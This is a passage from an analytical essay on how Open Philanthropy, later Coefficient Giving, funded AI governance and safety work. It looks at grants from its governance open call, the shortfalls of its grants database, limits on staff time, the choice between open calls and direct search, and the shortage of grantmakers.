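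Open Philanthropy also had a personal connection to Carnegie. Its *Research & Updates* lists an April 29, 2024 announcement that co-founder Holden Karnofsky was leaving for Carnegie, less than three months before the call opened and about a year before the grant. No public evidence links Karnofsky to the grant, though a critic of the funder could reasonably find the connection uncomfortable. Open Philanthropy had already supported Carnegie two years before the move, and a large foreign policy think tank is an obvious place for research on international governance.

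How much the call contributed depends on what would have happened without it. Staff who already knew Carnegie might have approached Sheehan themselves, in which case the call mostly saved them a search. The grant would count as a success for open calls if Sheehan proposed something staff would never have thought to ask for.

### Two small capacity-building grants

The capacity-building call funded some projects that were far too small for the governance call. Open Philanthropy recommended $22,450 for AI Safety Hungary, which runs seminars, gives career advice and supports fellowship programs organized by local groups. It also recommended $26,675 for Rutgers University so that the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini could produce one paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance. These two grants, both tagged to the capacity-building call, total about a fifth of the smallest grant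 tagged to the governance call.

The Rutgers paper would have fit the governance call's strategic analysis area if it had cost more. Its capacity-building grant is slightly surprising because the paper is direct research, though a paper can also improve public discussion of AI.

Anyone who looked only at the governance call would miss these grants and might underestimate the funder's willingness to take small risks on unfamiliar applicants.

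### Large grants that name no call

Established grantees continued to receive much larger sums outside the call. GovAI received $2.8 million for general support in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), which mentions no request for proposals.

That was one of several grants to GovAI in less than a year. Open Philanthropy recommended two totaling $1 million, apparently both in November 2024. Two more in February 2025 totaled $2,995,207, according to both Open Philanthropy's own list of grants and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, which copies the funder's description. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records another $441,613 that month for building up the field. With the June grant, these add up to about $7.2 million in eight months, more than all five tagged governance grants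 combined. GovAI also received some support in May 2025.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received a two-year grant of $11,510,081 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). That is about two and a half times the total of the five tagged grants.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Earlier support mentioned |
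|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | April 2024 |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | May 2025 |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 in two grants | General support | November 2024 |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Building up the field | December 2021 |
| GovAI | Apparently November 2024 | $1,000,000 in two grants | General support | October 2024 |
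| Global Shield | Probably early 2025 | $2,320,000 in two grants | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks | None |
| Tony Blair Institute | Not given | $636,000 over two years | Papers, roundtables and briefings on AI governance | None |
| AI Standards Lab | Not given | $200,000 | AI standards and risk management | None |

The table shows that funding outside the call continued on a large scale while the call was open. The amounts don't measure how much the funder preferred organizations it already knew, because general support for a whole think tank costs more than one project at Carnegie, wherever the application comes from. The funder also may not have invited all these grantees. A past grantee that asked its investigator for a renewal would still have received a grant with no tag.

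Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to the last three recipients mention neither a call nor earlier support. Global Shield planned to focus first on the United States and Australia, and also works on pandemics. The AI Standards Lab works on standards. For the Tony Blair Institute, Open Philanthropy recommended funding a series of projects led by Jakob Mökander. All three may have been newcomers that staff found without a call. If so, direct search was also bringing in new organizations, and critics can't assume that a grant not tagged to a call went to an organization Open Philanthropy already knew. But the descriptions might just lack a tag, and the undated grants might be older than the governance call.

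### What the grants database leaves out

The list of tagged grants would be incomplete even if every tag were correct. Berger warned in March 2025 that the funder's grants database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work". It generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because the funder does not want to take undue credit for their giving. This affects the governance call because applicants could let staff share their proposals with such donors, and an applicant funded by one of them would probably not appear in the database. Berger was considering whether to retire the database because it almost duplicated Good Ventures' own.

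Finding the tagged grants is also laborious. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a downloadable copy of the database, lists only each grant's name, organization, focus area, amount and date. It doesn't show how a grant came about, so a reader has to open each description and look for a mention of a call. The focus area doesn't narrow the search much, because "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" covers both governance and technical safety, and some governance work is listed under another heading. For example, a grant of about $2.3 million to ERA, which runs research fellowships, included a conference on technical AI governance but belongs to the capacity-building program.

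It is unclear whether some grants came from the governance call. One is the $5.4 million over four years that Open Philanthropy recommended for a new program in technical AI governance at the University of Oxford. If it came from the call, it would be by far the call's largest grant and would roughly double the known total.

The notes about earlier support are unreliable too. Good Ventures mentions none for Speculative Technologies' leadership program. Yet Open Philanthropy had previously recommended $250,000 for Brains, the same organization's program to train leaders of ambitious research efforts, and later recommended another $750,000. Both grants came from the funder's innovation policy program, which may explain why the AI safety grant's description omits them. The description of GovAI's February 2025 field-building grant refers to support from December 2021, although GovAI had received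 money only a few months before the 2025 grant. The notes may refer to the last similar grant rather than the last grant of any kind. An organization with no earlier support listed could therefore have received money from another of the funder's programs.

The four known tagged grants with dates also all come from February to April 2025, though the call stayed open until January 2026. They don't show whether different kinds of applicants won grants later, for example as news of the call spread beyond the people who heard about it first.

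The five known grants therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the winners were new to the funder. Suppose the call funded 40 projects (another invented number) and two of the five known recipients might be new. The other 35 winners are unknown, so the number of newcomers could be anywhere from 0 to 37.

The funder could settle much of this by adding a sentence to each grant description on how it learned of the opportunity. It has done so at least once, for a $95,500 grant to Ge Effektivt, which raises money for charities. Open Philanthropy explained that the grant's investigator, Melanie Basnak, learned of the opportunity while taking part in another group of donors, Meta Charity Funders.

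### Four ways to be new

Whether the governance call brought in new people depends on what "new" means. A grantee may never have received money from Open Philanthropy, may be unknown to the people its staff know, may not have worked on AI governance before, or may bring a view that the funder rarely hears. A grantee can be new in one of these ways but not the others.

Carnegie, Illinois and Speculative Technologies had all received money from the funder before. Hebrew University and the Institute for Security and Technology may be new grantees, because Good Ventures mentions no earlier support for either. This is only weak evidence, since Good Ventures also didn't mention the earlier support for Speculative Technologies.

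Kang's history shows how a count of new grantees can mislead. Open Philanthropy had recommended $800,000 for Kang to develop tests of how well AI agents can hack, and it attributed that grant to its 2023 call for benchmarks. The grant description mentions no earlier support. The funder's list of grants from around early 2025 also includes $680,000 to Kang for research on benchmarks. If the hacking project was Kang's first contact with the funder, Kang came in through an open call, the one for benchmarks. Illinois was already a past grantee when Kang won money from the governance call, so someone counting only that call's grantees would take the award as evidence that open calls fund people the funder already knows.

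It is much harder to tell which recipients were outside the staff's social network, because a grants database does not record acquaintances. Program staff could have known Kolt or Reiner for years without funding them. Speculative Technologies had worked with the funder's innovation policy staff but could have been unknown to the governance team. None of the five recipients can be shown to have been outside the network, and only Carnegie has a publicly documented personal tie.

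Three of the recipients already worked on AI governance. Kolt's laboratory is named after the subject, and Carnegie had studied AI policy for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) dates the institute's work on AI and national security to 2017. The institute's earlier subjects include the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

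Kang and Speculative Technologies are more likely to have been new to AI governance, though neither was new to the funder. Kang's earlier grants were for measuring what AI systems can do, and Speculative Technologies had trained leaders for research programs in general. The two recipients that may have been new to the funder already worked on AI governance. People who want open calls to reach new grantees would therefore point to different grants than people who want them to bring new skills into AI governance.

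Grant descriptions contain very little about what the recipients believe. The Institute for Security and Technology comes closest to having a different outlook from Open Philanthropy's. In its announcement, it wrote about adversaries and malicious actors getting hold of powerful chips and described its earlier work on helping the United States compete with China. Someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control might support export controls on those chips for a different reason. But Open Philanthropy had been funding people who did not share its worldview long before 2024, so a grant like this would not mark a change.

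A more informative case would be a grantee who thinks the danger of catastrophe is exaggerated, or who uses the money to argue against a policy that most of the field supports. Open Philanthropy invited research arguing against such policies, but none is mentioned in the five descriptions. Two or three sentences would rarely be enough to identify it, particularly since a grantee might come to oppose the policy only after receiving the money.

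## Staff time and the case for direct search

Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause if staff couldn't keep up. They fell behind within three months, and on October 16, 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had "overwhelmed our staff capacity to review them". It kept the call open but raised the bar for both the expression of interest and the full proposal. It said that staff, for lack of time, would now reject some applications they would previously have taken further.

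The call stayed open for another 15 months. Coefficient Giving closed it on January 25, 2026. It expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year, and it wanted staff to spend more of their time finding and filling important gaps in the field. It said it would probably hold more governance calls but hadn't decided when. It does not appear to have opened one by early December 2026.

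### How a longer queue raises the bar

Open Philanthropy intended to fund every application above its standard, but could do so only if staff had time to investigate them all. In a hypothetical example, a team has 1,000 hours for an open call. Reading a form takes half an hour, and investigating a proposal takes 40 hours. One applicant in ten has a project worth funding. Staff can recognize these projects from the forms, but must investigate each one before recommending it.

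| Applications | Hours spent reading | Hours left | Investigations | Deserving projects | Share of deserving projects investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 600 | 15 | 80 | 19% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 400 | 10 | 120 | 8% |

When applications triple, the number of investigations falls by half because staff spend more of their time reading applications. A project that had a 1 in 2 chance of being investigated now has about a 1 in 12 chance, even though neither the project nor the staff's opinion of it has changed.

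The staff also need some way to choose among the deserving projects. Suppose a quarter come from people with a strong track record and the rest from newcomers. If staff drew lots, newcomers would get about 15 of the 20 investigations when 400 people apply, and seven or eight of the ten when 1,200 apply. If staff instead start with applicants who have a track record, newcomers get 10 of the 20 investigations when 400 people apply. With 800 applications, the same preference leaves newcomers with none, because 20 deserving applicants with a track record are competing for 15 places.

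Open Philanthropy did not explain how staff applied the higher bar, so it's unclear whether they relied more heavily on track record in the governance call. But track record was one of the three main criteria on the first form, and it is one of the easier ones to check quickly. If staff did give it more weight, they would have added to the advantage that past winners already tend to have.

A funder can avoid some of this without hiring anyone. In the example, if staff cut each investigation to 10 hours, they could investigate 40 of the 1,200 applicants instead of 10. They would probably make more mistakes, but they would overlook fewer good projects. They could also close the call after the first 400 applications, which is simple but favors people who hear about it early.

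### Why staff wanted to find grantees themselves

Muehlhauser, who still led the governance grantmaking, explained the closure in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from May. His team funds proposals that people send in, renewals for past grantees, and new organizations that staff help to create. For new organizations, staff identify something the field lacks, look for a strong founder and help that person start quickly. Muehlhauser wanted dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and technology to check whether countries are keeping an agreement.

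Muehlhauser gave two reasons for moving toward this kind of work. His team had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and many critical gaps had drawn no good applications. The work takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to proposals or renewing grants, so the team had to close the call, although he would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

An open call may not be enough for some projects, such as developing technology for checking compliance with agreements. The best person to lead such a project might be a chip engineer who has a good job and has never thought about arms control. This engineer is unlikely to come across a call for AI governance proposals and wouldn't have a plan to submit. A staff member could explain the problem, introduce the engineer to someone who knows about inspections, and offer money for the first year.

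However, the governance call may have contributed to the shortage of founders by discouraging new organizations with broad aims. Some people who wanted to start something larger than a company scorecard may have read the instructions and given up.

Berger made a more general argument in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026). The funder had traditionally tried to make each additional dollar do about as much good in one area as in another, an approach that involves comparing existing opportunities and supporting those above its bar. Berger thought this could miss some of the best opportunities because they didn't exist yet. For many of Coefficient Giving's best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, build an organization. These grants were far above the bar once there was something to fund.

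Berger acknowledged that new grantees take much more work per dollar at the beginning. The hope is that they can use much more money later. Here is an invented comparison:

- Staff spend 400 hours on an open call and fund ten projects at $500,000 each. That is $5 million, or $12,500 per hour.
- Staff spend 400 hours creating one organization, which receives $1 million in its first year, or $2,500 per hour. Later they spend 40 hours on a $10 million renewal. The total is now $11 million for 440 hours, or $25,000 per hour.

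The new organization looks like a poor use of staff time in the first year and a good one after the renewal. But if one of the ten projects from the open call grew in the same way, the call would move more money per hour of staff time, at about $34,000 per hour ($15 million for 440 hours). The case for direct search therefore depends on whether organizations that staff create are more likely to grow than those that apply. It also depends on what the organizations achieve, since moving money quickly is useful only if the projects are good.

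### What the MATS example supports

Berger's main example of a successful early grant was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the program that later became MATS. Students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative were running it as a side project because they thought software engineers needed a summer program to prepare for AI safety work. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff.

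By 2026 MATS had a few dozen full-time staff and was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. It admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff.) Those figures are impressive, but we can't tell from them how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. A program this selective probably admits many people who would have done well without it.

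MATS is good evidence that a funder should sometimes take a chance on a small, unproven group. It is weaker evidence for direct search, because in Berger's account the students already had the idea and were working on it. People in that position can apply to an open call. They might have struggled with the governance call, which put a lot of weight on track record, but that is a reason to keep open calls and change their criteria.

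MATS was also chosen as an example in hindsight, because it succeeded. Judging the strategy fairly would require knowing how many similar grants Open Philanthropy made around 2019 and how many of those grantees faded away. One success like MATS could justify many failed grants, so a low success rate would not necessarily count against early grants. But without that rate, nobody outside the funder can compare early grants with grants to established groups.

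Berger also warned against the "strategic funder" trap. A funder that decides what the world needs and then hires people to carry it out may start treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Grantees often know more than the funder about their own subject or country, and Berger thought a funder that supports whatever meets its standard is more likely to respect that knowledge. He hoped Coefficient Giving could take more responsibility for solving problems without losing this openness, and expected the right balance to vary among its teams.

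The danger matters especially in governance, where Muehlhauser had long worried about funding work that turns out to do harm. An applicant with an unwelcome idea at least shows it to the staff. If staff write the plan and then choose the founder, they are less likely to hear that the plan is wrong, and a founder who depends on their money has good reason not to tell them.

Muehlhauser wrote that much of his team's success in creating grantees had come from finding people outside its immediate networks. This partly answers the worry that direct search favors people the staff already know. If so, direct search can bring in newcomers, perhaps including some who would never have applied. He didn't name the founders or say how many there were, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his claim.

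### An open call that increased giving

Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety research, which covered 21 research areas, suggests that a large open call doesn't have to overwhelm the team that runs it. According to Coefficient Giving, the call helped the technical safety team increase its total giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants. These totals cover all of the team's grants, so they don't show how much went to applicants from the call.

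The team had been short of staff. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Cotra, who then led it, estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in grants the year before and thought that more staff could easily double its giving. Cotra was the only person working mainly on technical safety grants at the time, and put off an open call because nobody was available to handle the applications. In late 2024 Favaloro also said that a shortage of grantmakers had been holding back the work, and that the shortage was partly due to difficulty hiring technical people. Favaloro set up a new team and hired several junior grantmakers before publishing the call.

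Berger later said that spending on technical safety in 2024 had been too slow. He blamed disappointing results from earlier grants and trouble finding qualified senior people, including a failed search for someone to lead the work. Staff had also been slow to notice that better AI systems were making safety research more useful, since researchers could now test some of their predictions on real models.

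The team designed the call to save time. Open Philanthropy limited the first form to 300 words and marked the topics it liked best and a few for which it would set a high bar. Applicants could request from about $50,000 to $5 million. A written proposal and a short video call would usually be enough to decide on a small grant. Staff expected to move even faster on some requests for research expenses, such as the cost of using AI companies' models. They reserved longer discussions for larger grants and set a higher bar for new research organizations.

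The call also had a deadline of April 15, 2025. Staff then left the form open for three months, mainly for people they had asked to revise and resubmit. They warned that replies would be slower because most of the team had moved on to later stages of the process. Even this call stretched the staff, but the deadline let them stop reading new forms and concentrate on the proposals they had, whereas the governance team kept receiving forms for 18 months.

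Open Philanthropy changed its approval process for the technical call to help the team move faster. Berger didn't specify the change in his letter, but he added that other teams were considering something similar. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, describes a later change across its AI and biosecurity work. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff had also shortened investigations and dropped some steps, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. They approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. He is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

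If the governance team had worked this way in October 2024, it might have been able to keep its original bar. It could easily have copied some of the changes by setting a deadline, ranking its six subject areas and deciding quickly on small requests instead of asking people who needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first.

Other differences between technical and governance proposals would have remained. A technical researcher can often describe an experiment in 300 words, and a reviewer who knows the field can judge whether it would work and what it would show. If the experiment fails, the funder has usually lost only the money. A governance proposal may depend on what a legislature will do in two years, and a badly judged campaign can make officials less willing to listen to anyone else. Staff have good reason to spend longer on governance proposals, or at least on those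 that involve contact with officials. A historical study of weapons inspections carries much less of this risk and could probably have gone through a faster process.

Technical safety and governance also seemed to need different things. By early 2025 Berger thought that technical safety had enough promising lines of research and mainly lacked money and people. An open call suits that need, because many researchers already have laboratories and can change topics if someone pays for the work. Muehlhauser's list of gaps in governance was largely made up of organizations and tools that nobody had built yet.

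### The shortage of grantmakers

Muehlhauser wrote the post to attract applicants for grantmaking jobs. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The organization often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and it had just extended this round's deadline to May 24 because too few people had applied.

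Several readers doubted that the shortage was unavoidable. One posted a rejection letter from the same hiring round, which said that Coefficient Giving had received more than 1,500 applications, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary. That doesn't quite follow, since most of the applicants may have been unsuitable, but the number suggests that the funder's standards were a large part of the problem. According to the letter, the applicants who stood out had meaningful experience of AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. That rules out many people who have worked for ordinary foundations, as Green-Lowe had complained.

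Muehlhauser replied that his team had hired several people straight from university who did well within 18 months, but that it could take on only a few at once because experienced managers were also scarce. Another reader suggested hiring more managers, but that is difficult. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies, and that they think they would do about as much good there.

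A reader named Scott raised a harder objection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two to investigate applicants, and distributes millions of dollars on their advice. Scott, who had sometimes done this work, argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Scott also named five organizations that could put an extra $10 million to good use.

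Muehlhauser did not comment on the five individually. He said a good organization might still lack money because it wanted other donors, its next project was below the bar, or staff hadn't had time to look at it again. He added that, as far as he knew, nearly all of the fund's grants went to applicants. Most of the staff time he hoped to gain would go into developing strategy and creating new grantees, which takes much more time and knowledge of the field.

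This is a reasonable defense of hiring full-time specialists, but it doesn't explain why temporary reviewers couldn't have kept the governance call going. They might have read the initial forms or investigated low-risk research projects while permanent staff looked for founders. Coefficient Giving may have decided that even training them and checking their work would be too much work. Muehlhauser doesn't discuss the option in his post.

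Funders vary widely in how many grants they make per employee. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and made 226 grants in 2025, worth roughly $400 million. Manifund, an online platform, made 234 grants with about one employee. The comparison is loose, because Manifund's grants averaged only about $26,000 and it relies on outside grantmakers who make their own decisions. Coefficient Giving's true total is also probably higher, since the Bulletin counts only its public grants and its technical safety team alone reported more than 200.

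Coefficient Giving keeps its staff small partly by choice. Berger was proud that it moves more money and makes more grants per employee than most foundations of its size, and he wanted to keep its "relatively light staffing ratio" as it grew. It still planned to hire about 70 people across the organization in 2026. It also hoped to save time by using AI for tasks such as writing up grants and estimating their cost-effectiveness.

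Another commenter questioned whether more grantmakers would help, arguing that if a funder has plenty of money and few strong applicants, its staff may do more good by running projects themselves. The answer depends on how well staff can create new grantees, and the commenter had seen no evidence that justified much confidence in this. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" so far, and another reader mentioned a handful of organizations that might count as examples, but judging how well staff do this would require a list of attempts and results.

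Berger had warned in March that spending staff time on new organizations might keep AI giving from rising much in 2026. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025. The expected increase doesn't settle whether direct search works, because existing grantees received some of the largest sums. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, was to get more than $70 million over two years. Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But some new organizations can clearly use a lot of money. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It did not say publicly whether staff had recruited Irving or he had approached them.

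Staff time was still the main limit on Coefficient Giving's work, and the organization expected to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

### Open calls after the governance call closed

Coefficient Giving continued to use open calls. Its biosecurity team asked for work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, and *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* (2026) set a deadline of May 11 and a limit of 500 words for the first form. The capacity-building call was still open in August.

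The call on global health and wellbeing under advanced AI was more open to newcomers than the governance call. Mousa invited people who had never worked on the future of AI and said that proposals for new organizations were in scope. Grants would usually last two years.

In September another team asked for proposals for "Launchpad Funds", new or growing funds that would make grants in global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving expected to make at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million, and at least three larger ones of $10 million or more. If these funds succeed, people outside Coefficient Giving will choose some of the grantees. That could ease a shortage of staff, though Berger doubted that moving grantmakers from the funder's payroll to a grantee's saves much.

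Applicants to the forecasting call fared worse. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend about $8 million to $10 million on AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It stopped accepting proposals on February 7, 2026, and announced 18 days later that it was winding down its forecasting program. Staff would still evaluate the proposals they had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. Applicants had spent time on proposals, and part of the money was gone before they got an answer. A funder that searches directly can also change its mind, but fewer people will have done unpaid work by then.

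The closest replacement for the governance call may come from another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Hazell, who announced the governance call in 2024, moved to Astralis in 2026 and apparently drafted its call on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Astralis ran that call with Macroscopic Ventures and set a fixed deadline, as the technical safety team did.

On September 9, 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, which falls between an open call and direct search. It publicly invites people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* compares what AI needs with the institutions that keep other industries safe, such as the investigators who study aviation accidents. Someone who wants to start an independent body to investigate AI incidents could therefore respond to the call. A law professor seeking two years of funding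 to study liability would have more trouble, because Tailwind is for founders. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders already work at the leading AI companies, where its staff would probably have looked anyway.
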